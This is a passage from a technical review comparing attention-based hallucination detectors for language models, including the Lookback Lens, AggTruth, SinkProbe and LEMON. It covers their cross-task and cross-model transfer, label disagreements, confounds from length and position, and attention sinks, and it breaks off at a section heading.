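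AggTruth's lead over the Lookback Lens is partly due to head selection. When trained on questions and tested on summaries, AggTruth's Sum variant scores 58.2% on XSum with all heads, well below the retrained Lookback Lens, and reaches 67.0% only after dropping about half the heads. Matys and colleagues report the selection method that came closest to the best test-set scores. This favors AggTruth somewhat, because the Lookback Lens had no such choice of settings. When trained on summaries and tested on questions, selection makes almost no difference (72.2% against 72.4% on HotPotQA), so it can't explain AggTruth's 20-point lead there.

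### Why did transfer to questions fail?

One possible explanation is that the detector relies on attention over the whole prompt. Matys and colleagues suspect that changing the prompt's wording or layout therefore changes the detector's inputs, even if the model uses the passage in exactly the same way.

The pattern of failures gives this some support. The released classifiers do badly on all the question-answering data in the new study (55.4%, 50.6% and 50.6%) and reasonably well on all the summaries (66.6%, 63.5% and 72.2%). Even the classifier trained on the original Natural Questions answers fails on HotPotQA, while retraining on the new Natural Questions answers raises the HotPotQA score by 20 points. The new question-answering data therefore contains a usable signal that the original classifiers do not detect. A different prompt could cause this, as could a different arrangement of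 documents, since the original prompts placed the right document between two irrelevant ones.

But Matys and colleagues compare only the complete detectors, so their experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Besides defining the source differently from the Lookback Lens, AggTruth uses totals instead of ratios of averages, takes each token's features one step later, rescales the inputs and balances the classes. The one-step shift is probably too small to matter over eight-token windows, but any of the other differences could contribute. A direct test would compute the lookback ratio on the passage alone and leave everything else unchanged. The whole-prompt explanation would also need to be consistent with the detector's good transfer from questions to summaries, where it counts the whole prompt too.

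Response length may also affect transfer. If a head gives a constant 0.6 of its attention to a 500-token source, its lookback ratio is about 0.06 after 20 generated tokens and 0.31 after 150. A detector trained on long summaries could therefore learn patterns that depend on position and are of little use in short answers. This would help explain why transfer is harder from summaries to questions than in the other direction. It could explain why one team measured 66% and another 52% only if the answers in the two studies also differed in length.

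### The disagreement over labels

The mismatch between the two teams' labels, already described for CNN/DM and Natural Questions, extends to XSum. The table gives the share of Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses that GPT-4o judged free of hallucination:

| Dataset | Original study | AggTruth study |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM | 49.6% | 74.4% |
| XSum | 49.0% | 63.2% |
| Natural Questions | 67.8% | 54.9% |

The original study has lower figures than the other study for summaries but a higher one for questions. Stricter GPT-4o instructions in one study should have lowered its figures for both, so the different samples and prompts probably matter too.

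For Natural Questions, Chuang and colleagues also counted how many greedy answers contained an accepted answer string. They found 71.2%, close to GPT-4o's 67.8%. The two measures are not equivalent, because an answer can contain the right string and still add something the source doesn't support, but their agreement suggests that the original rate is reasonable for that set-up.

There is no such check for the summaries, where the gap is widest. The README's command for labelling the CNN/DM summaries lists the XSum file as the reference. This is probably a documentation error, since about half the summaries passed, and nearly all would have failed if GPT-4o had compared them with unrelated articles. Still, anyone who rebuilds the labels should check which file the script reads. Chuang kept the original rates in the 2026 thesis.

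A detector's AUROC depends on which hallucinations the judge marks, though not directly on how common they are. If one set of labels includes every small unsupported detail and another includes only plain contradictions, detectors trained on them learn to find different things. The CNN/DM labels in the AggTruth study also include only about half as many hallucinated summaries, which leaves fewer examples of hallucination to learn from.

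However, the labels can't be the main reason for the failure on questions. The retrained Lookback Lens, the hidden-state classifier and AggTruth Sum all learned from the same CNN/DM labels, and Matys and colleagues tested them against the same question-answering labels, so poor labels would have hurt all three. But on HotPotQA, the Lookback Lens scored only 52.3%, while Sum scored 72.4% and the hidden-state classifier 70.7%. The label disagreement better explains differences of a few points between the studies, and it is a good reason not to compare their absolute scores closely.

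### Newer models

Matys and colleagues also tested AggTruth on three models released in 2024: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini and a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B compressed to 4 bits per parameter. They left out the Lookback Lens because its code was hard to adapt to models other than Llama 2, so these results are about passage attention in general, not the lookback ratio. The table shows the AggTruth variant they highlighted for each model, alongside the best of three hidden-state layers for each test set.

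| Model | Detector | Questions → XSum | Questions → CNN/DM | Summaries → HotPotQA | Summaries → Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AggTruth JS-Div | 68.9 | 72.2 | 76.6 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hidden states | 60.7 | 62.3 | 86.0 | 76.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | AggTruth JS-Div | 67.4 | 64.7 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Hidden states | 61.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 64.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AggTruth Sum | 62.5 | 60.9 | 74.9 | 62.5 |
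| Gemma-2-9B | Hidden states | 57.9 | 64.4 | 60.4 | 61.0 |

AggTruth scores higher in nine of the 12 comparisons. Its transfer scores range from 61 to 85%, so it usually beats chance by a useful margin but isn't reliable enough to use on a new task without testing. No single aggregation is best for every model, but Matys and colleagues recommend Sum as the default because it is the most stable and quickest to compute.

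The Gemma results also suggest that as models improve, detectors will have fewer hallucinations to learn from. GPT-4o judged 92.6% of Gemma's CNN/DM summaries free of hallucination, which left only about 74 bad summaries. The hidden-state classifier trained on layer 42 of Gemma scored 31.6% on HotPotQA, so far below chance that reversing its predictions would have made it a passable detector. With so few errors to learn from, a classifier can easily pick up features that happen to correlate with hallucination in one dataset and with supported text in another.

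Two papers from 2026 report results for the Lookback Lens itself with newer models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, Qwen3-14B processed text from other open models, and a detector based on its lookback ratios scored 83.8%. The ratios can therefore still be informative with a recent model, though this result provides little evidence about how the detector performs on new tasks.

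*FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) tests transfer across the six sources in the HaluBench benchmark, with Qwen3-8B as the reader. When the detector moved from the source used to set it up to the other five, its average AUROC fell by 15 points, to 51%. This version was much simpler than the original. It averaged the ratios of at most ten heads, chosen with about 150 labels per source, and had no trained classifier to weight the heads. Chuang and colleagues' detector also lost up to 14 points in transfer when they cut it to ten heads, so the result is stronger evidence against the simplified version than against the full Lookback Lens.

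## Which attention heads carry the signal, and what does the ratio measure?

No small group of heads accounts for the accuracy of the Lookback Lens. Chuang and colleagues ranked the 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7B-Chat by their coefficients in the full detector, then trained new detectors on only the top 10, 50 or 100. The table shows the AUROC of these detectors, in percent, on a new task with predefined spans.

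| Transfer | Heads chosen | 10 | 50 | 100 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions → summaries | Largest coefficients, either sign | 71.2 | 82.3 | 82.8 | 85.3 |
| Questions → summaries | Most positive | 65.1 | 74.9 | 75.4 | – |
| Questions → summaries | Most negative | 59.5 | 67.5 | 74.4 | – |
| Summaries → questions | Largest coefficients, either sign | 79.2 | 80.3 | 81.1 | 82.0 |
| Summaries → questions | Most positive | 66.3 | 70.3 | 74.4 | – |
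| Summaries → questions | Most negative | 66.4 | 70.2 | 73.0 | – |

With ten heads, the detector loses 14 points in one direction and fewer than three in the other. With 100 heads, it comes within 2.5 points of the full detector in both directions, so the other 900 or so heads add only a little. The ranking of heads is rough because the inputs are unscaled, so a coefficient's size depends partly on how much that head's ratio varies. A better selection method might improve the ten-head detector.

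The same team also trained detectors on four layers at a time, which gives each one 128 heads:

| Layers | Questions → summaries | Summaries → questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 69.6 | 64.0 |
| 5–8 | 75.6 | 70.1 |
| 9–12 | 75.4 | 68.3 |
| 13–16 | 81.2 | 78.2 |
| 17–20 | 80.8 | 78.2 |
| 21–24 | 64.4 | 73.1 |
| 25–28 | 66.0 | 74.4 |
| 29–32 | 66.4 | 71.4 |

Layers 13 to 20 are the best for detecting hallucinations. A detector that uses the 128 heads in layers 13–16, chosen only by location, scores within three points of one that uses 100 heads chosen by coefficient. These layer numbers apply only to Llama 2. Mistral-7B also has 32 layers of 32 heads, but Bar-Shalom and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two models' lookback ratios at matching positions.

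Matys and colleagues object that the head ablation covered at most a tenth of the heads and used only predefined spans. In their own tests, which used eight-token windows and AggTruth's features, the best results usually came from about half the heads or more, though sometimes far fewer were enough. For Gemma-2-9B, a detector trained on summaries scored 74.9% on HotPotQA with a tenth of the heads and 69.7% with all of them. For Llama-3.1-8B, dropping heads made almost no difference. So the finding that more heads are always better probably doesn't hold beyond the original set-up.

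### Heads with negative coefficients

For heads with negative coefficients, more attention to the model's own text predicts a supported answer. Positive and negative heads are both informative, but neither group alone predicts as well as a mixed selection of the same size.

Chuang and colleagues conjecture that the positive heads specialise in grounding the answer in the source, while the negative heads keep the answer consistent with what the model has already written. They did not test this, though it is plausible because a model writing a summary has to keep track of whom "he" refers to as well as what the article says. In one answer they show, the model adds the unsupported phrase "and in Germany in the 14th century". During that phrase, the ratios of the most positive heads drop and those of the most negative heads rise slightly. We would expect this from the coefficients, and it doesn't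 show what the heads do.

They also infer from the ablation that both kinds of head are critical for the model to generate factual text. The ablation doesn't support this, because it removed inputs from the classifier and left the language model unchanged. It shows only that the classifier needs both kinds. Testing whether the model needs them would require intervening on the heads themselves.

A negative coefficient can also arise for purely statistical reasons. Suppose the ratios of two heads both rise as an answer gets longer, but only the first also responds to whether the text is supported. A good classifier gives the first head a positive coefficient and the second a negative coefficient, because subtracting the second cancels the effect of length. The second head then looks like a "consistency" head although it has nothing to do with consistency. This could easily happen, since Matys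 and colleagues found that the attention features of different heads are highly correlated.

One way to avoid the problem is to examine each head separately. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) does this when choosing heads for a modified lookback ratio, ranking them by KL divergence, a measure of how far a head's distribution for positive examples is from its distribution for negative ones. Matys and colleagues compared each head's average attention to the passage in supported and hallucinated windows. For most of their models and datasets, most heads gave the passage significantly more attention in supported windows, and for some datasets nearly all did. This counts somewhat against the idea that a large class of heads works the other way. But they measured the total share of attention, not the lookback ratio, and overlapping windows make a significance test too likely to find differences.

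The best evidence that opposite signs are real comes from models that describe images. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) divided each head's attention among the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the model's own output, then tested how well each head's share predicted hallucination in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Even within a single model and task, a larger share predicted hallucination for some heads and a smaller share did for others. Because each head was tested alone, correlations between heads can't explain the opposite signs.

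However, the association between image attention and hallucination changed direction between captioning images and answering yes/no questions about them. If text models behave similarly, a coefficient learned on summaries could be wrong for question answering, which would help explain the transfer failures Matys and colleagues observed. Wang and colleagues also found that averaging the heads within each layer lowered accuracy in every setting, so the pattern across individual heads is more informative than the overall amount of attention on the source.

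### How length changes the ratio

If the share of attention a head puts on the source stays fixed, its lookback ratio rises as the answer grows. In the earlier example, with 0.6 of the attention on a 100-token source, the ratio rises from 0.13 after 10 generated tokens to 0.43 after 50.

The reason is easier to see if we rearrange the formula. With $s$ for the source's share of attention, $N$ for the source length and $m$ for the number of generated tokens,

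$$\frac{LR}{1-LR} = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{m}{N}$$

The first factor describes how the head divides its attention. The second depends only on length, so at any given token it is the same for every head. If the split stays fixed, going from 10 generated tokens to 50 multiplies the right-hand side by five.

How much this matters depends on the head. The table compares three hypothetical heads on a 100-token source. The first spreads its attention evenly over all tokens, the second always puts 0.6 of its attention on the source, and the third is a "local" head that always puts 0.9 on the last few generated words.

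| Generated tokens | Even spread | Source always gets 0.6 | Source always gets 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Averaging per token fully corrects for length in the first head, but it creates a trend in the other two that wasn't there before. Real heads presumably fall between these cases.

Taking logarithms turns the length factor into a term added equally to every head's value, so subtracting one head's value from another's removes it. The Lookback Lens uses the ratios themselves, so the cancellation would only be approximate. Even so, using coefficients of both signs could help a classifier reduce the effect of length.

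A classifier trained on predefined spans may exploit differences in span length. If a head always gives 0.6 of its attention to a 500-token source, its ratio averages about 0.22 over a supported response of 200 tokens, but about 0.31 over a short hallucinated phrase around token 150. A classifier could use this head to partly separate the two spans, even though the head's share of attention to the source never changes. Using eight-token windows removes the difference in length, but the windows still differ in position.

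AggTruth's Sum feature has the opposite problem. To address it, Matys and colleagues add another input, the passage's share of all tokens so far. For a head that spreads its attention evenly, both Sum and this share fall from 0.91 after ten generated tokens to 0.50 after 100, so the classifier can subtract the expected decline. But the classifier can also use the share to infer how far into the answer a window is, and could learn that late windows are more often hallucinated, which wouldn't correct the attention features. Matys and colleagues report no comparison with and without the input, so we can't tell which effect it has.

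### Is the detector partly tracking position?

Position matters because hallucinations often cluster toward the end of an answer, as Niu and colleagues found in RAGTruth. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, split long summaries into fifths and used an entailment model to score how well the source supported each part. For Llama-3.1-8B with an 8,000-token source, the score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last. Scores for human-written news summaries dipped in the middle and then recovered, so the decline isn't inherent in summarizing.

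Longer answers also contain more errors overall. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that, for one model on a dataset with widely varying response lengths, the hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest fifth.

Yang and colleagues suggest that attention explains the decline. Llama-3.1-8B gave nearly four times as much attention to the last sentence of its summary as to the first or middle one. Mistral-7B attended to all three sentences about equally, and its summaries showed no consistent decline. This fits the original lookback hypothesis, but the two models differ in many other ways.

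Position could also produce negative coefficients directly. If a head's split of attention between the context and the answer is stable, its lookback ratio rises through the answer. If hallucinations also come late, a high ratio on that head goes with hallucination, and the classifier would give the head a negative coefficient because its ratio tracks position in the answer.

The closest test of this worry again involves images. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied seven detectors of objects that a caption mentions but the image does not contain. One adds up the attention a word gives to the image, and another adds up the attention it gives to the caption so far. Over six models, these two had average AUROCs of 81.3% and 81.2%, while the word's token position in the caption alone gave 79.7%.

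Next they tested the effect of a word's position in captions by LLaVA-1.5-13B. In one version they deleted all the sentences before the word, which moved it earlier. In the other they replaced those sentences with generic text unrelated to the image, which removed the content but kept the word's position nearly the same. By comparing the two, they attributed 93% of the drop in the image-attention score and 98% of the drop in the caption-attention score to position. With a prompt they chose to expose this weakness, detectors that depended on position fell to near chance.

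That result weakens the case for simple measures of attention, but it may not apply fully to the Lookback Lens. Chen and colleagues tested single scores that add up attention, whereas the Lookback Lens learns a separate coefficient for each head and can cancel a trend the heads share. Image attention also beat position by more than five points on the newer Qwen3VL-8B, so position wasn't the whole signal on that model.

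Wang and colleagues report a more encouraging result for head-by-head methods. They matched each hallucinated word with a supported word at a similar position and measured how each head's attention differed between the two. The top 10% of heads in one half of the data accounted for 21 to 33% of the squared differences in the other half, compared with 10 to 12% expected by chance. Removing the normal trend with position changed this share by only about three percentage points. The two studies are compatible because total attention on the source may mostly track position, while the pattern across heads may carry information beyond position.

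For text, the obvious check is how well position alone ranks the same eight-token windows. None of Chuang and colleagues' baselines used position alone. Until someone runs that check, it's hard to say how much of the Lookback Lens's 66% on a new task comes from attention to the source.

### Attention sinks

A head can also put a lot of weight on the source without using much of its content. Many heads give a large share of their attention to a token with little meaning, called an attention sink, which is often the special marker that opens the prompt. The Lookback Lens counts the whole prompt as context, so attention to that marker counts as looking back.

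Suppose the head in our example moves 0.5 of its attention onto the first token and leaves 0.1 for the other 99 tokens of the source. The source still receives 0.6 in total, so the average stays at 0.006 and the ratio at 0.13. If we left out the first token, the ratio would be about 0.02. The original formula can therefore give the same ratio to a head that attends across the article and one that attends mostly to a start marker.

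*Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) treats attention to sink tokens as noise. It divides the weight on each retrieved token by the total weight on the retrieved text. This removes the effect of sinks outside that text, but it also discards the total attention on the text, which is what the lookback hypothesis is about.

### SinkProbe

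Binkowski and colleagues take the opposite view and treat sinks as the signal. Their detector, SinkProbe, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. For each head, it computes a sink score for every token in the prompt and answer:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{T-i}\sum_{u=i}^{T} A_{u,i}$$

Here $T$ is the total number of tokens and $A_{u,i}$ is the weight that token $u$ gives to token $i$. The score is roughly the average attention that a token receives from itself and everything after it. If every later token gives half its attention to the start marker, the marker's score is about 0.5. (The printed formula adds up one more weight than it divides by. This hardly matters for early tokens, but it inflates the scores of the last few and leaves the final token without one.)

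SinkProbe sorts each head's scores, keeps the $k$ largest, and passes those from all heads to a logistic regression. The regression does not use information about which tokens the scores came from. Because a score depends on later tokens, the method suits finished answers better than text a model is still writing.

The highest-scoring token is nearly always in the prompt and is typically the start marker. From the third rank on, the tokens increasingly come from the answer, especially in maths problems. Most top sinks are special markers, spaces, punctuation or formatting. When Binkowski and colleagues used a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, the classifier kept only 1 to 4% of its inputs, with the middle and final layers contributing most. That looks more concentrated than the signal in the Lookback Lens, but such a penalty tends to keep one of several correlated inputs and drop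 the rest. Importance was more widely spread under a different measure.

#### The link to the lookback ratio

Binkowski and colleagues argue that several earlier detectors implicitly depend on attention sinks. They derive an exact relation to sinks for a detector based on the eigenvalues of attention graphs, but say that sink scores and the Lookback Lens's lookback ratios are not algebraically related. The two are still linked because total attention is fixed, so a sink in the answer takes weight away from the source and lowers the lookback ratio (in its original orientation). A sink in the prompt can keep the ratio high even when the model uses very little of the source.

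This is a good account of what the ratio misses, as in the start-marker example above, but it doesn't show that the Lookback Lens works *because* of sinks. A head could spread its attention evenly over the last 50 words the model generated, with no sink, and its ratio would still be low.

#### Value vectors

A large attention weight has little effect if the token's value vector is short. A token with weight 0.5 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.05. A token with weight 0.05 and a value vector of length 2 contributes twice as much. Start markers tend to have short value vectors, so a head that attends mostly to one may contribute very little. Neither the lookback ratio nor the sink score accounts for the length of the value vectors.

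Binkowski and colleagues conclude that their classifier relies mainly on sinks with *long* value vectors. Their evidence is indirect. For Llama-3.2-3B on two datasets, they compared the length of the attention output in hallucinated and correct answers at each layer. The difference peaked in the same middle layers where the classifier's coefficients were largest, but the two didn't match in other layers. The conclusion is also in some tension with their finding that the top sink, usually the start marker, is already a strong signal on its own. They caution that none of this shows that sinks cause hallucination, and that settling the question would require experiments that change how sinks form.

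#### Results, mostly without a source

The table gives AUROC for the Lookback Lens and then SinkProbe. Both used the same type of classifier and the same five-fold cross-validation.

| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-3.5 | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 83.5 / 84.5 | 84.3 / 85.4 | 81.6 / 82.4 | 84.1 / 81.1 |
| UMWP (maths problems) | 74.9 / 75.7 | 87.7 / 89.6 | 83.8 / 87.9 | 86.6 / 87.6 |
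| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 74.1 / 78.5 | 77.3 / 76.1 | 76.7 / 77.8 | 80.4 / 82.1 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 81.1 / 83.5 | 85.0 / 87.7 | 86.8 / about 88 | 86.6 / 87.8 |
| NQ-Open (search questions) | 74.3 / 75.8 | 81.6 / 82.1 | 77.6 / 78.9 | 78.2 / 78.7 |
| SQuADv2 (reading questions) | 76.5 / 76.9 | 76.7 / 76.4 | 77.6 / 79.8 | 78.3 / 79.0 |
| HaluEvalQA (question answering) | 83.6 / 84.7 | 82.8 / 84.6 | 87.9 / 89.0 | 83.7 / 84.9 |

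SinkProbe beats the Lookback Lens in 25 of the 28 pairs and has the best score of all seven methods in 23. But its average lead over the Lookback Lens is only a little over one point, and scores on many datasets vary by more than that from fold to fold. SinkProbe is also more flexible, since Binkowski and colleagues tried nine values of $k$ and report the best. In half the cases the best value was 100, which gives the classifier 100 inputs per head, compared with one for the Lookback Lens. However, they find that values below ten score almost as well.

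More importantly, most of these datasets don't test contextual hallucination. GSM8K and UMWP contain maths problems, while TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and NQ-Open contain questions without a passage. SQuADv2 was designed for reading comprehension, but its passages may have been missing too, because the dataset description lists a "nocontext" version and the models got 76 to 82% of the answers wrong. An error in these tests is usually a wrong fact or a wrong calculation, so the results are weak evidence of which method is better at catching a summary that departs from its article.

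The Lookback Lens scores between 74 and 88% on the five datasets that have no source passage. The "context" in those datasets is only the instructions and the question, so the detector can't be picking up a failure to use a supplied document. It could be picking up inattention to the question, or the length of the answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested detectors on NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD and found that simple statistics of answer length could match or beat semantic entropy, a well-known method that compares the meanings of several sampled answers. The study didn't test the Lookback Lens, but that detector's inputs also depend on answer length.

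## Can a detector trained on one model be used on another?

A Lookback Lens trained on one model can work on another, but only after a translation between the two models' attention heads. Without this step, its accuracy drops to about chance. Chuang and colleagues used a linear regression to translate between two sizes of Llama 2. LEMON, a detector from 2026, needs no translation because it ignores the order of the heads. A third option is to have one fixed model read text written by any other model, so the detector always uses the same set of heads.

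### Heads have no shared numbering

The Lookback Lens identifies each head by its position. For example, coefficient 300 belongs to head 12 in layer 10 of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Another model may not have a head at that position, and if it does, that head was trained separately and may do something different. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, Llama-2-13B has 1,600 (40 layers of 40), and Qwen2.5-3B has 576 (36 layers of 16).

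Even in models of the same shape, the numbering is arbitrary. The output of an attention layer is a sum over its $H$ heads:

$$\text{output} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{h}V^{h}W^{h}$$

Here $A^h$ holds the attention weights of head $h$, $V^h$ holds its value vectors, and $W^h$ is a learned matrix that converts the result back to the size of the hidden state. Because the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter, the model would generate the same text if we swapped heads 3 and 7 in a layer, along with all their matrices. But a trained Lookback Lens would multiply those two heads' ratios by the wrong coefficients. Two separately trained models differ at least in the order of their heads in every layer, and there is no record of which head in one corresponds to which head in the other.

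Bar-Shalom and colleagues give an example from RAGTruth in which Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both wrongly wrote that a restaurant that is closed on Mondays opens from Monday to Sunday. At the word "Sunday", the correlation between the lookback ratios of heads in the same position in the two models was 0.04. Head 13 in layer 30, for instance, had a ratio close to the maximum in Llama and close to zero in Mistral. Over 104 hallucinated words that both models produced, the correlation averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19. The models may still have heads with similar functions, but a head's position in one model is almost no help in finding its counterpart in the other.

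### Mapping heads by regression

Chuang and colleagues transferred their detector from Llama-2-7B-Chat to Llama-2-13B-Chat in five steps:

1. They trained the usual detector on the 7B model's responses and lookback ratios.
2. They ran the 13B model on the same responses, so that both models had processed identical text.
3. For each training example, they averaged each head's ratio, which gave 1,024 numbers from the 7B model and 1,600 from the 13B model.
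4. They fitted a linear regression that predicts the 7B model's numbers from the 13B model's.
5. For a new example, they used the regression to turn the 13B model's 1,600 ratios into 1,024 estimated ratios, and gave those to the 7B detector without retraining it.

The regression doesn't pair up heads. It estimates each 7B head as a weighted sum of all 1,600 heads in the larger model. With $M$ for the table of weights and $\mathbf{c}$ for the constants, the estimate is $\hat{\mathbf{v}}_{7B} = M\mathbf{v}_{13B} + \mathbf{c}$. Putting this into the detector's formula gives

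$$\mathbf{w}^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{v}}_{7B} + b = (M^{\top}\mathbf{w})^{\top}\mathbf{v}_{13B} + (\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{c} + b)$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary lookback detector for the 13B model, with coefficients $M^{\top}\mathbf{w}$ that the team obtained by translation instead of by training on labels.

$M$ has more than 1.6 million entries, so the regression needs many examples. With only 1,000, one per summary, it could reproduce the 7B model's ratios perfectly on the training text and still predict them poorly on new text. Cutting the responses into spans or windows provides more examples, though they are not independent.

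The table compares the transferred detector with one trained on the 13B model's ratios. In the last row, the training and test questions come from the training and test sets of Natural Questions, so only the model changes. Scores are AUROC in percent.

| Trained on → tested on | Spans, trained on 13B | Spans, transferred from 7B | Windows, trained on 13B | Windows, transferred from 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
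| Questions → summaries | 84.0 | 73.5 | 60.4 | 58.8 |
| Summaries → questions | 84.3 | 78.2 | 60.8 | 60.5 |
| Questions → other questions | 93.3 | 80.6 | 63.7 | 62.4 |

The transferred detector clearly works, but on predefined spans it scores 6 to 13 points lower than the detector trained on the 13B model. On windows the drop is less than two points, but even the detector trained on the 13B model scores only 60 to 64% there, which leaves little room for a drop. Chuang and colleagues describe the transferred detector's scores as only slightly worse, which is true only for windows. When the task stayed the same, the transferred detector also improved the 13B model's output in detector-guided decoding.

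The 63.7% in the last row also suggests that overlapping windows inflated the 7B detectors' own-task scores. In that row, the training and test questions are separate and the score is more than 20 points lower, although the model is also different.

The regression saves work only for someone who has the finished 7B detector and plenty of text, but no labels. It requires running the 13B model on the 7B model's responses, which already had labels. Anyone who has those labels can train a new detector directly on the 13B model's ratios, an approach that scored higher in all six comparisons.

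Using two Llama 2 models also made the transfer easier. Both divide text into the same tokens, so their ratios line up position by position. At any token, the length factor in the lookback ratio (generated tokens divided by source tokens) is the same for both models. Some of the variation in the 7B model's ratios is therefore easy to predict from the 13B model's, even if the heads have nothing else in common.

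*Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (Heo, Shafipour and colleagues, 2026) found that a linear map captures much of the relationship between the attention keys and values of different-sized models in the same family. Attention weights depend on the keys, so this finding makes a linear map between lookback ratios more plausible. But the models in each pair studied had the same number of key and value heads, while the two Llama 2 models have different numbers.

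### LEMON, a detector that ignores head order

LEMON, by Bar-Shalom and colleagues, is a neural network whose score stays the same if the attention heads within a layer are reordered. It represents an answer as a graph, with one node for the whole prompt and one for each group of eight response tokens. Links run from earlier nodes to the later ones that attend to them, and each link carries the average attention weight for each head. Each response node carries the average probability that the language model assigned to its tokens when generating them.

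LEMON drops attention weights below 0.1 before it builds the links. This makes the graph much smaller, but it also removes much of the attention that the lookback ratio measures. A head that spreads 0.6 of its attention evenly over a 100-token source gives each token 0.006, far below the cut-off. So LEMON mostly uses sharp attention to particular tokens, not total attention to the source.

The network then combines each node's numbers with those of the earlier nodes linked to it. The best-performing version does this separately for each head, using the same learned parameters for all of them. Finally, the network averages over all heads and layers and converts the average into a score. Because the heads share parameters and an average doesn't depend on order, renumbering the heads doesn't change the score. The same network can also be used on models with different numbers of heads, such as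 270 and 1,600.

The drawback is that, unlike the Lookback Lens, LEMON can't learn that a particular head is reliable. It can only learn that certain patterns of attention go with hallucination, whichever head they appear in. This version doesn't use the layer number either, although the middle layers were the most informative in Llama 2. A second version, which mixes information across heads and layers, scored slightly lower.

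#### Testing on an unseen model

The main experiment used the three RAGTruth tasks and six models: Llama-2-7B and 13B, Mistral-7B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, and Qwen2.5-3B and 7B. Each detector was trained on data from all three tasks and five of the models, then tested on the sixth model.

The plain lookback baseline arranges each model's ratios in a 40-by-40 grid, fills the empty cells with zeros, and fits one logistic regression to all five training models. Each coefficient therefore applies to up to five unrelated heads.

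A second baseline tries to align the heads first. It pairs layers at the same relative depth, such as layer 16 of 32 with layer 20 of 40, and then matches heads with similar average lookback ratios. The table shows the average AUROC over the three tasks.

| Unseen model | Lookback ratios | Lookback, aligned | Hidden states | Token probabilities | LEMON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 48.8 | 61.3 | 52.9 | 57.8 | 74.9 |
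| Llama-2-13B | 53.9 | 54.2 | 52.5 | 52.3 | 75.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.5 | 57.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 68.5 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 52.4 | 60.6 | 50.3 | 58.3 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.3 | 50.1 | 49.3 | 61.6 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0 | 58.7 | 52.2 | 61.1 | 66.3 |
| Average | 51.5 | 57.1 | 51.4 | 59.8 | 69.4 |

Without alignment, detectors trained on lookback ratios or hidden states perform close to chance on an unseen model. Alignment helps, but they still do worse than token probabilities, which need no training. LEMON has the best average for all six models.

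LEMON's lead over token probabilities comes mostly from question answering, where LEMON averages 76% and token probabilities average 58%. The averages are 66% and 61% on summaries, and 66% and 60% on business descriptions. On Mistral-7B's summaries, token probabilities do better than LEMON, at 71.1% to 64.1%.

LEMON also uses token probabilities, so its score doesn't measure attention alone. Without them it scores 65.6%, while a similar network that uses only the probabilities scores 64.5%. Attention and token probabilities therefore seem about equally useful on an unseen model, and using both adds around four points. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues replaced the order-independent parts with an ordinary network that depends on head position, the score fell to 58.7%. This is good evidence that the attention data transfers because LEMON ignores head order.

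The labels may also have affected the results. RAGTruth has human annotations for Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, and LEMON averages 73% on these models. Bar-Shalom and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B to mark hallucinations for the other three models, on which LEMON averages 66%. They checked 90 of the responses Qwen had labeled and found that its main error was flagging supported text, especially in answers and business descriptions. In one case, it flagged the statement that a restaurant is in Santa Barbara, although the record listed that city. Such errors could account for some of the gap, as could differences between the models.

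#### New families and new labels

For each of the six models, the training pool includes another model from the same company, so the main experiment doesn't test transfer to an unfamiliar family. A harder experiment comes closer by training each detector on a single model and testing it on the other five, at least four of which come from other families. LEMON still averages 66.9%, compared with 59.8% for token probabilities, 53.1% for aligned lookback ratios and 51.4% for plain ones. So it doesn't depend on having a model from the same company in the training data.

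LEMON also transferred to ten other models, averaging 67.7% against 53.8% for token probabilities. But these models answered questions from memory, without a source, and each test had at most 100 responses. The result is encouraging for error detection in general but provides little evidence about contextual hallucination.

A few labels from the new model change this comparison considerably. In another experiment, Bar-Shalom and colleagues used labelled responses from the new model to train one logistic regression on LEMON's internal features and another on lookback ratios. With ten labelled responses, LEMON's features were 2.2 points better. With more, the two performed about equally well. Lookback ratios are therefore still informative in newer models, but the coefficients learned on other models don't carry over. Retraining the simple lookback-ratio detector may be enough for anyone who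 can label more than a handful of responses.

Hidden-state detectors have the same problem, because a given coordinate of a hidden state has no fixed meaning across models. In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on two model families and tested them on a third. Existing detectors that learn from a model's internals scored around 50%. Their own detector, which learns from the relations between different parts of the hidden states, scored about 79 to 83%. Most of their tests were trivia, maths and coding problems, so these figures aren't comparable with LEMON's. Both detectors transfer because neither relies on a particular coordinate or head meaning the same thing in every model.

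### Why the regression worked when alignment mostly failed

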